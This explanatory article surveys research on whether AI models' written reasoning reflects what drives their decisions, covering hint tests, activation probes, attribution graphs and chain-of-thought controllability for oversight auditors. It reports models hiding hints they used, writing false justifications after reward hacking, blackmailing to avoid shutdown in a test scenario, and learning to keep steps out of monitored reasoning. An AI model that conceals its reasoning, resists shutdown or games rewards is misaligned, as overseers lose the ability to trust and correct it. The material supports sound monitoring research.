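- **Correction:** The model's structured text was wrong, and they replaced it with the right one.
- **Counterfactual:** The text was right, and they introduced a change that implied a different decision.

Let $m$ be the model's own text, $y$ its decision and $C$ the rule. A star marks the version after the edit. A model is self-consistent on a case if $C(m) = y$. It passes the stricter test if $C(m^*) = y^*$ as well, meaning that its new decision follows from the edited text. The researchers tested twelve open models with random sampling turned off, which removes most of the variation that repeated runs without edits would measure.

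| Edited text | Self-consistent, average | Also after the edit, average | Self-consistent, Qwen3-235B | Also after the edit, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading rubric | 63% | 46% | 83% | 70% |
| Fact-checking list | 70% | 46% | 45% | 10% |
| Table query | 29% | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| Program trace | 46% | 23% | 74% | 16% |

Agreement between a text and a decision is therefore weak evidence that the decision depends on the text. This is clearest for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on program traces. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the output directly from the program's code rather than from the trace. That is a reasonable response to a trace that contradicts the code, especially as the standard instructions didn't mention that somebody might edit the trace. But a company can't assume that a reviewer's edit will change the decision.

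Models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. This is a concern for human oversight, because reviewers mostly want to correct mistakes. However, corrections apply only when the model had already produced a wrong text, and those cases may be harder, so the difference could be due to the difficulty of the cases rather than the direction of the edit.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the structured text as the ultimate truth raised its strict score from 52% to 63% in grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training it to prefer answers that follow the edited text raised the grading score to 73% and left the fact-checking score at 29%.

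Moving the rule into a program worked much better. The model copied the structured text into a tool call, and the tool calculated the decision. For the eight models tested this way, the gap between the two scores fell below three points in most cases. Because the tool made the decision, the smaller gap shows that the models copied the text accurately, but not that they relied on it to decide. This is another reason to have a program, rather than the model, apply the company's deletion rule.

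Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so their results may not apply to reasoning models.

### Which sentences matter most

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write its own replacements instead of inserting edits. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each sentence $S_i$, they went back to just before it and generated 100 continuations, each beginning with a new sentence $T_i$. They kept those where the new sentence differed in meaning ($T_i \not\approx S_i$) and compared the final answers with answers from runs that kept the original:

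$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the answer with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the answer without it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical.

Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more than sentences that retrieved facts or calculated. The researchers call these influential sentences thought anchors. In one problem, the task was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's first answer was 20, based on four bits for each of the five digits, but the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. Sentence 13 of the model's reasoning was a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Demanding an answer immediately after sentence 13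 did not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Truncation in general has this weakness, since it favours the sentences that carry out a plan over the one that chose it.

This evidence comes from one model and 20 solutions, but it suggests that an auditor with limited time should first test the sentences where the agent chooses or changes its approach.

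Removing such a sentence is difficult because the model may write it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept regenerating until the content stayed out of the rest of the chain. They tested this in a scenario where a model about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly affected the decision. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. When removed content could return, all categories of sentence looked about equally important.

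### Reading the result

A step may have contributed to the answer even if changing it leaves the answer the same, because the chain may contain the same support twice. For example, a model might find the triangle's third side with the Pythagorean theorem and also recognise 5, 12, 13 as familiar side lengths. Deleting either line leaves the answer at 30 cm, although the model may have used both. An auditor can test for this by deleting both together. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully deal with steps with such independent support.

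An unchanged answer may also mean that the model corrected the altered step, so the auditor has to read the new continuation. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors such as $3 + 4 = 6$ and compares both the continued reasoning and the final answer with the correct answer. If the model corrects the sum in the text, the written reasoning still contributed to the result. If the error remains in the text but the final answer is right, the model must have corrected it outside the text.

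Finally, the model may ignore a sentence that it would never have written. Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other chains, had effects close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

Even when changing a step changes the answer, the written reasoning may be incomplete. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", but that never mentioned the hint. As they pasted more of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the hinted answer became steadily more likely. The reasoning influenced the answer even though it omitted the hint that had shaped it. Hint tests check for this kind of omission directly.

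They found something similar in hiring decisions. The sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between one model's decisions for Black female and White male candidates, although such reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. Editing those sentences could change a decision, but an auditor would not learn about the bias by reading them.

### When the provider hides or locks the reasoning

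To run the full test, an auditor must be able to write part of the model's reasoning and have the model continue from it. The LIFT score also requires the probability of the original answer. Open-weight models allow both, but Somov and colleagues note that most closed models do not allow this control. The number of runs is another limit. Solutions in the thought-anchors study averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence would take about 14,400 runs for one solution.

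An auditor who has only a provider's summary or encrypted reasoning can't run the full test. Testing an open-weight model instead shows how that model behaves, not how the company's agent does.

An auditor who can read the reasoning but not edit it can still change things outside it. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor changes the factor presented as decisive in the chain of thought, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The auditor may also be able to choose the factor from a summary of the reasoning, but a mismatch could then result from an error in the summary.

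If no reasoning is visible, the auditor can run one set of sessions where a simulated register returns "no hold" and another where it returns "active hold". Each session should start from the beginning, because some providers check whether earlier messages have changed. If the agent keeps its plan in a separate task list, the auditor can also delete the hold check from the list and see whether the agent still queries the register.

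If the agent deletes the account only when the register returns "no hold", its decision depends on the reply. But this doesn't show that the reply affected the decision through the reasoning the agent gave. To test that, an auditor needs to be able to either edit the reasoning or access the model's internal activations.

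## Looking inside the model for steps the text leaves out

An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine what the model computes between one written word and the next. Researchers have used this access to find steps that a model took without writing them down, as well as written steps that it did not carry out. The methods are still mostly research tools, and they can miss steps that the model took.

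### Activations, probes and attribution graphs

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. These numbers are part of its activations, the values it computes while processing text. A later layer can use an earlier layer's result before the model writes anything, so the model has to write out intermediate steps only when the chain of reasoning is too long for its layers to complete.

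A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. For example, an auditor could record activations from runs with and without a legal hold and train a probe to tell the two kinds of run apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the hold, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

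An attribution graph maps the computation behind one output word. To build one, researchers first train a substitute for parts of the model. The substitute is made of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The graph shows which features are active and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others. Because the graph describes the substitute, it may not match the original model, so researchers check it by suppressing or swapping features in the original.

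### A middle step that never reaches the page

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024 that newer models have long since overtaken. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The middle fact, that Dallas is in Texas, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The graph contained this route:

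1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital.
3. Together, these two groups activated features that push it to write "Austin".

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the unwritten step. The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

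### Written arithmetic that does not match the computation

The same model correctly added 36 and 59. In the graph, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ended in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

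That explanation came after the answer, so it is a report on the work rather than a chain of thought. In another case, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4. The graph indicates that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever the prompt suggested.

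These examples show that such mismatches happen, but not how often. The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from the successes. They also had a clear guess about the cosine problem before they looked, and an auditor reading an unfamiliar session may not have one.

### Predicting a wrong step from its graph

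In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to check written steps automatically. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and replaced one component in every layer with an interpretable substitute. They built a graph for each written step and reduced it to statistics, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to detect wrong steps from these statistics.

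The second and third columns give the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best alternative | Correct steps flagged when the graph classifier catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
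| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but the classifier was compared only with statistics and probes based on the model's outputs and activations, not with a judge that reads the step. For the logic and arithmetic problems, the researchers already had a program that could label every step automatically, and an auditor with such a program would not need the classifier. On school mathematics, the false-alarm rate is far too high for routine checking. Zhao and colleagues say the method requires too much computation for practical verification.

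The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on school mathematics, below the best alternative. After training on school mathematics, it scored 45.8% on logic, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic (90.5%) and matched the one trained only on school mathematics at that task (70.6%), but scored 65.2% on logic. An auditor would therefore probably need labelled errors from the kind of work the agent does.

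The researchers also corrected an error by altering a feature. When calculating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. The features helped cause these errors, but two repairs don't establish that the method works in general.

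### Answers readable before the reasoning ends

If activations already contain the final answer when the model starts writing, the reasoning may be for display. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. At points throughout each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

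- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the chain off and made the model answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and said which answer it indicated, if any.

They called reasoning performative when the answer could be read from the activations, or obtained by forcing the model to answer, well before the text revealed it. To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the chain. A difference near 0 means the two rose at about the same rate, as they should if the model is working out the answer in writing.

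| Model | Recall questions | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the recall questions, the probe was often accurate from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, it began with at least 90% confidence in one answer and never dropped below that. In one chain, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The difference between the two question types is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose score on the science questions was still about half its score on recall.

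A confident early probe reading doesn't prove that the rest of the text is useless. In another chain, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2, an older version of the language. Later text in the chain identified the question as being about Python 3, and the model changed its answer. A model that keeps its first answer may still have used the remaining text to check it.

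Expressions of doubt only roughly indicate which kind of reasoning the auditor is reading. According to the paper's abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. But in DeepSeek-R1's recall chains, backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations together occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model expressed doubt and when the probe's prediction changed.

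For agents, the important decision is often whether to make a tool call. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted this decision from the model's activations, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, so at the low end the early signal seldom controlled what the model did. When the behaviour did reverse, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

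Other decisions seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, found that a probe trained on activations predicted the decision little better than a text-only baseline through the first three quarters of the reasoning. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), then rose to 0.976 at the end. The paper warns that activations from the end of the reasoning may contain information copied from the text, so a match between the probe and the stated reason at that point is weak evidence that the reason existed beforehand.

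In the account-deletion example, an auditor could probe for the decision to delete before the agent queries the hold register. A strong signal at that point would be grounds for suspicion, but only an intervention test on the register's reply would show whether a hold would still stop the agent.

### Reading words the model has not written

A probe can look only for something its designer chose in advance. Anthropic's researchers tried a more open search in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company released in July 2026 with a shorter account, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's activations at a given layer make it more likely to write, immediately or later. For activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it calculates

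$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

$J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer, measured over a thousand prompts. $\text{norm}$ rescales the result, $W_U$ converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and $\text{softmax}$ turns the scores into probabilities.

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens's readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, which is the order the calculation requires. In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The readout included "nine" and then "seven", although the model was writing only the sentence.

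The researchers tested whether models used these intermediates by swapping them. For a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", replacing the internal representation of "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, swaps to a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the intermediate was a real step and not just another representation of the answer.

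The study also found information that was present but not used. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An auditor who found "hold" in an agent's activations therefore couldn't assume that it had affected the deletion.

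Ordinary probes have a similar weakness, because much of what they detect may have little influence on the answer. The researchers built probes for the unwritten middle facts and split each one into the part that matched the lens and the rest. The matching part accounted for about 10% to 15% of a probe's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the matching part fixed.

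An empty readout also does not show that a step didn't happen. Sonnet 4.5 could break lines of text at the right width with no character count in the readout, but numbers appeared there when the model was asked for the count. Asking an agent about legal holds could likewise bring the concept into its activations, so an auditor should use activations from the original run.

One result supports reading the chain of thought. When the researchers disabled the strongest lens directions while the model solved school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell much less if it could write out its working. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally, so the written steps apparently helped it reach its answers.

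### Access, cost and gaps

All these methods need access to activations, so a company that doesn't use an open-weight model would normally have to ask its provider to run them.

These methods vary widely in how much compute and human work they need. Attribution graphs require a trained substitute for parts of the model and someone to interpret the features. Probes take little compute to run but need examples of each thing they are meant to detect. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix per layer, which the auditor computes once for each model. After that, reading the lens is fast enough to screen many sessions.

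Each method also has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs include nodes for activity that the substitute fails to reproduce. They also don't show why the model attends to one part of the prompt instead of another, so the graph for the cosine problem could not show what made the model use the user's answer. The Jacobian lens lists separate words without showing how they relate, and it may not clearly show a concept that takes several tokens. Monitoring with the lens might also miss some harmful plans, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations it reads.

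### Which missing steps internal evidence can separate

Internal evidence is most useful for steps that consist only of reasoning, which an auditor cannot check against the action log.

| Kind of missing step | What internal evidence can show |
|---|---|
| Too small to need writing | That the model did the step, but not whether a reader needed to see it |
| Done but not written | That the step happened and mattered, if changing its internal representation changes the answer as expected |
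| Written but not done | That the answer came by another route, if altering that route changes the result |
| Neither written nor done | Very little, because the tools may have missed the step |

Auditors who inspect a model's activations can confirm that it took an unwritten step more reliably than they can rule one out. For example, a model might be asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answer "Austin". If the auditors find no sign of Texas in the activations, the model may have used a memorised shortcut, or their tool may have failed to detect the step.

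The action log already shows that the agent never queried the register to check for a hold. Activations might help explain why. If "hold" appeared in the readout before the deletion, the agent may have considered the check and skipped it. The activations still could not show whether the customer's account had a hold, because the agent never opened the register containing that information.

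## How inputs, instructions and training can remove steps from the reasoning

The text a model receives, the instructions it follows and its training can each keep a decisive step or influence out of its chain of thought, even if nobody has altered the stored record. Models often act on a clue in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Instructions to change the reasoning rarely worked in tests published in March 2026, but by September one of the strongest models was following them more than half the time when its chains were short.

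### The hint test

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the clue probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the clue. The score is

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning mentions the clue}}{\text{all switched answers}}.$$

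Runs where the model keeps its first answer don't count, because the clue had no visible effect to disclose. A few switches happen by chance, so the researcher needs to know how often the model picks the option the clue suggests when no clue is given. The test can't score a model that ignores clues.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and argued that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. Later researchers have varied the clue, using an expert's opinion, a line of metadata that contains the answer, or a mark beside the correct option in a series of worked examples.

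A company could run the same test on the account-deletion agent, using a copy of its system in which the register returns "active hold". It would send one set of requests with the note that the account "must go today" and one set without it. If the agent stops at the hold without the note but deletes the account when the note is included, the note caused the deletion, and the auditor can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

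### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers gave the models several kinds of hint, some correct and some deliberately wrong. In a neutral hint, they might tell the model that a Stanford professor favoured option A. In a more troubling one, they told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

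When the models used a hint, they mentioned it this often:

| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, on average | 25% | 39% |
| The kind that includes unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

In one case, Claude answered D to the plain question and C after the researchers added metadata pointing to C. Its reasoning for C did not mention the metadata.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports disclosure rates of 20% for Claude and 29% for R1 on potentially harmful prompts. These rates probably cover several kinds of troubling hint, while the second row of the table covers only one. Claude disclosed more than R1 on that kind and less on the others, so a test with a single kind of hint is a poor basis for ranking models.

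The chains that omitted the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models did not leave it out to save space. The models also tended to disclose the hint less often on harder questions. An auditor might expect the opposite, since a hard question should require the model to write out more of its reasoning.

The researchers rewarded an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems. They expected that a model which relied more on its written reasoning would also disclose more. Disclosure at first rose by a relative 63% on the MMLU exam questions and 41% on the GPQA science questions, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. Measured up to those levels, the gains were only about 11 and 6 percentage points.

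### Rewarding the shortcut

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The models often wrote a false argument instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk. A hint points to fish, the wrong answer. The model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct and never mentions the hint.

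Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, distinguishes omitting a clue from inventing a justification. An invented justification is a false statement in the text, and a judge with the right reference material can catch it, as with the invented twelve-month limit on legal holds. When the agent omits an influence, the text contains no false statement to check, so the auditor has to find the omission by running the agent again without the suspected influence.

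Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived. The questions were multiple choice, the models came from only two developers, and the tasks were not hard enough to require written reasoning. Both models are also old. The study is good evidence that a reasoning model can base its answer on something and leave it out of its written reasoning, but an auditor can infer little about a current agent from the rates of 25% and 39%.

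### Can an unmentioned hint still work through the text?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint does not prove that a chain of thought is unfaithful. They reason that a written explanation has to compress a computation spread across the whole model, so it will leave out some of what mattered, but the steps that remain may still be real.

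They first repeated the usual test on three small models, using three question sets and three kinds of hint. In every combination, the reasoning did not mention the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers. They then applied other tests to those chains.

Replacing the whole chain with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B when black squares marked the hinted option. In another test, researchers trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that the method could evaluate contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This standard is lenient because one such step is enough, and the method works only where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning.

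The researchers also asked whether a model that fails to mention a hint once would mention it if it tried again. For each question, let $n$ be the number of sampled answers that switched to the hinted option and $c$ the number of those whose reasoning mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions it, averaged over the questions, is

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

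With the hint from a professor, gemma-3-4b-it came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers mentions the hint, so it rises quickly with k even when disclosure is rare. If 2 of 20 switched answers mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10, faithful@8 is 0.65, and faithful@16 is 0.97. Faithful@1 is the relevant figure for an auditor, who usually has only the text of the one run that deleted the account. The paper's abstract attributes much of the non-disclosure to tight token limits, but the experiment gave the models more attempts, not more tokens per attempt. Chen and colleagues found that chains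 that didn't disclose the hint were longer than those that did, which also counts against that explanation, although they studied different models.

### Measuring the path through the reasoning

Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct influence on the answer from its influence through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be the plain question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the chain written without the hint, $c_h$ the chain written with it, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the original chain, and the indirect effect leaves the hint out but uses the chain that the hint shaped:

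$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

In a made-up example, the hinted answer might have a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor its chain, 0.30 with the hint alone, and 0.40 with the chain alone. The direct effect would be 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.30, even though the chain never mentions the hint.

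With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Neither effect was consistently larger. The direct effect was larger for gemma on two of the question sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it. Chains that didn't mention the hint also influenced the answer by making the other options less likely.

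The researchers repeated parts of the work on two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and again found indirect effects in several settings. Qwen was an exception with the metadata hint, where its chains made the hinted answer less likely even though the hint still made that answer more likely overall.

The judge that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the chains that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the "..." test and the forgetting test on chains that contained no words from the hint, and those findings held. The errors are more worrying for faithful@$k$, because a single false positive among 16 attempts counts as disclosure.

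The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues show that a reader cannot count on the text to reveal what influenced the model, and Zaman and Srivastava show that a text with such a gap may still have helped produce the answer. The second result fits the earlier finding by Macar and colleagues that pasting reasoning shaped by a hint into a prompt without the hint changes the answer. In the account deletion, the sentence "the hold looks outdated" could therefore be a real cause of the deletion even if the reasoning never mentions the note that prompted that sentence.

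Zaman and Srivastava's compression argument is less convincing for the rewarded shortcuts, because arguing that fish causes cancer adds something false rather than just leaving a factor out of a summary.

An attacker can also redirect an agent's whole plan by planting text in a web page, email or file. This is called prompt injection.

### Telling a model how to reason

A hint works without any request to hide it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, presents CoT-Control, a test suite that researchers at OpenAI and several universities used to test whether a model can also change its reasoning when told to. A model that can do so might be able to keep a step out of the text whenever it has a reason to.

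Each of the suite's more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lower case, adding a given word to every sentence, or avoiding certain keywords. The problems cover science, general knowledge, tool use and software repair. Controllability is the share of chains of thought in which the model follows the instruction.

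The keyword instructions are the most relevant to missing steps. In one task, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. In the account deletion example, the equivalent instruction would be to reason about the request without writing "hold". An auditor who searched the reasoning for "hold" would find nothing, even if the model had described the hold in other words.

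The researchers tested 13 models, which Shivam lists in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*: five from OpenAI, three Claude models, four open-weight models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, and DeepSeek R1. All of them struggled to control their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most scored below 10%, although the same models followed between 37.8% and 69.3% of comparable instructions about their final output.

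Sources disagree on the highest score. OpenAI gives a maximum of 15.4% for "any current frontier model", while The Decoder gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI may not have counted that model as current because it was a year old by then, though DeepSeek R1, which had the lowest score at 0.1%, was just as old. By either figure, the models failed much more often than they succeeded.

The models failed even though they understood the instruction. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. Stronger models also tended to discuss the instruction in their reasoning even when told not to, which a monitor could easily detect.

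Several things affected the scores:

- **Size.** Larger models in two open-weight families had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off.
- **Length.** Models had less control when they reasoned for longer.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten as its training went on.
- **Knowledge of monitoring.** Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points.

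Models probably score lower on long chains partly because each extra sentence is another chance to break the instruction. A model with a 99% chance of obeying the instruction in each sentence would obey it throughout a ten-sentence chain 90% of the time, but throughout a 200-sentence chain only 13% of the time. A model that scores low on long chains could therefore still control any one passage well, which may be all it needs to hide a single step.

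OpenAI also cautions that following a harmless instruction from a user is only a proxy for a model concealing its own plan, and that some features of the text are easier to control than others. The researchers didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. They proposed the measure as an early warning, and OpenAI began to report it for new models.

### Six months later

The warning came quickly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models followed instructions about their reasoning this often:

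| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These three figures cover the same range of chain lengths, so shorter chains alone can't explain the rise. They are not directly comparable with the 0.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, which was for chains of 10,000 characters (very roughly 2,500 tokens). The March finding that models can barely control their reasoning no longer holds for the strongest models.

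A company can unintentionally cause an agent to leave steps out of its reasoning. For example, it might instruct a customer-service agent "Do not discuss legal matters", intending this to apply only to replies to customers. A model with little control over its reasoning would probably still mention the legal hold in its chain of thought, but one with more control might omit it there too. The auditor should therefore store the full instructions with each session and check them for anything that could limit what the agent writes.

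### When training grades the reasoning

If the reward in training depends on the wording of the chain of thought, a model can increase its reward by changing only the wording. Suppose an agent gets one point for completing a deletion and loses half a point if its reasoning contains a plan to skip a check. If it writes that it will skip the hold check and then does so, it scores 0.5. If it skips the check without mentioning it, it scores 1, the same as an agent that did the check. Penalising suspicious wording can therefore remove the wording without changing the behaviour, which leaves a monitor with less evidence to examine.

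OpenAI has committed not to apply this kind of pressure directly to its frontier models' chains of thought. The Decoder notes that training a model to write shorter, tidier or more consistent reasoning, even without targeting suspicious content, could also make the text reflect less accurately what the model is doing.

Rewards can also make a chain of thought more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reward a model for the mutual information between its chain of thought and its output, which is how much reading the chain reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. The method needs no labels or monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

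They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through training. One had been trained for brevity, one against a monitor, and one on artificial documents. All three became easier to monitor. In models without this problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning text, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

This is encouraging, but a chain can predict an answer while omitting what caused that answer. For example, the false argument for fish predicts the answer "fish" very well. The method should help most against empty or irrelevant reasoning, and an auditor would still need hint tests to look for influences the chain omits.

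### OpenAI's study of where monitorability is lost

Making models more capable can also damage their written reasoning as a side effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models as possible causes. It measures two proxies rather than monitorability itself: no-CoT capability (how well a model performs without writing any reasoning) and controllability.

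Under Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, no-CoT capability matters because a model that can fit more dependent steps into its layers needs to write out fewer of them. An agent that once had to write out the terms of a hold, the date and the conclusion might then write only the conclusion.

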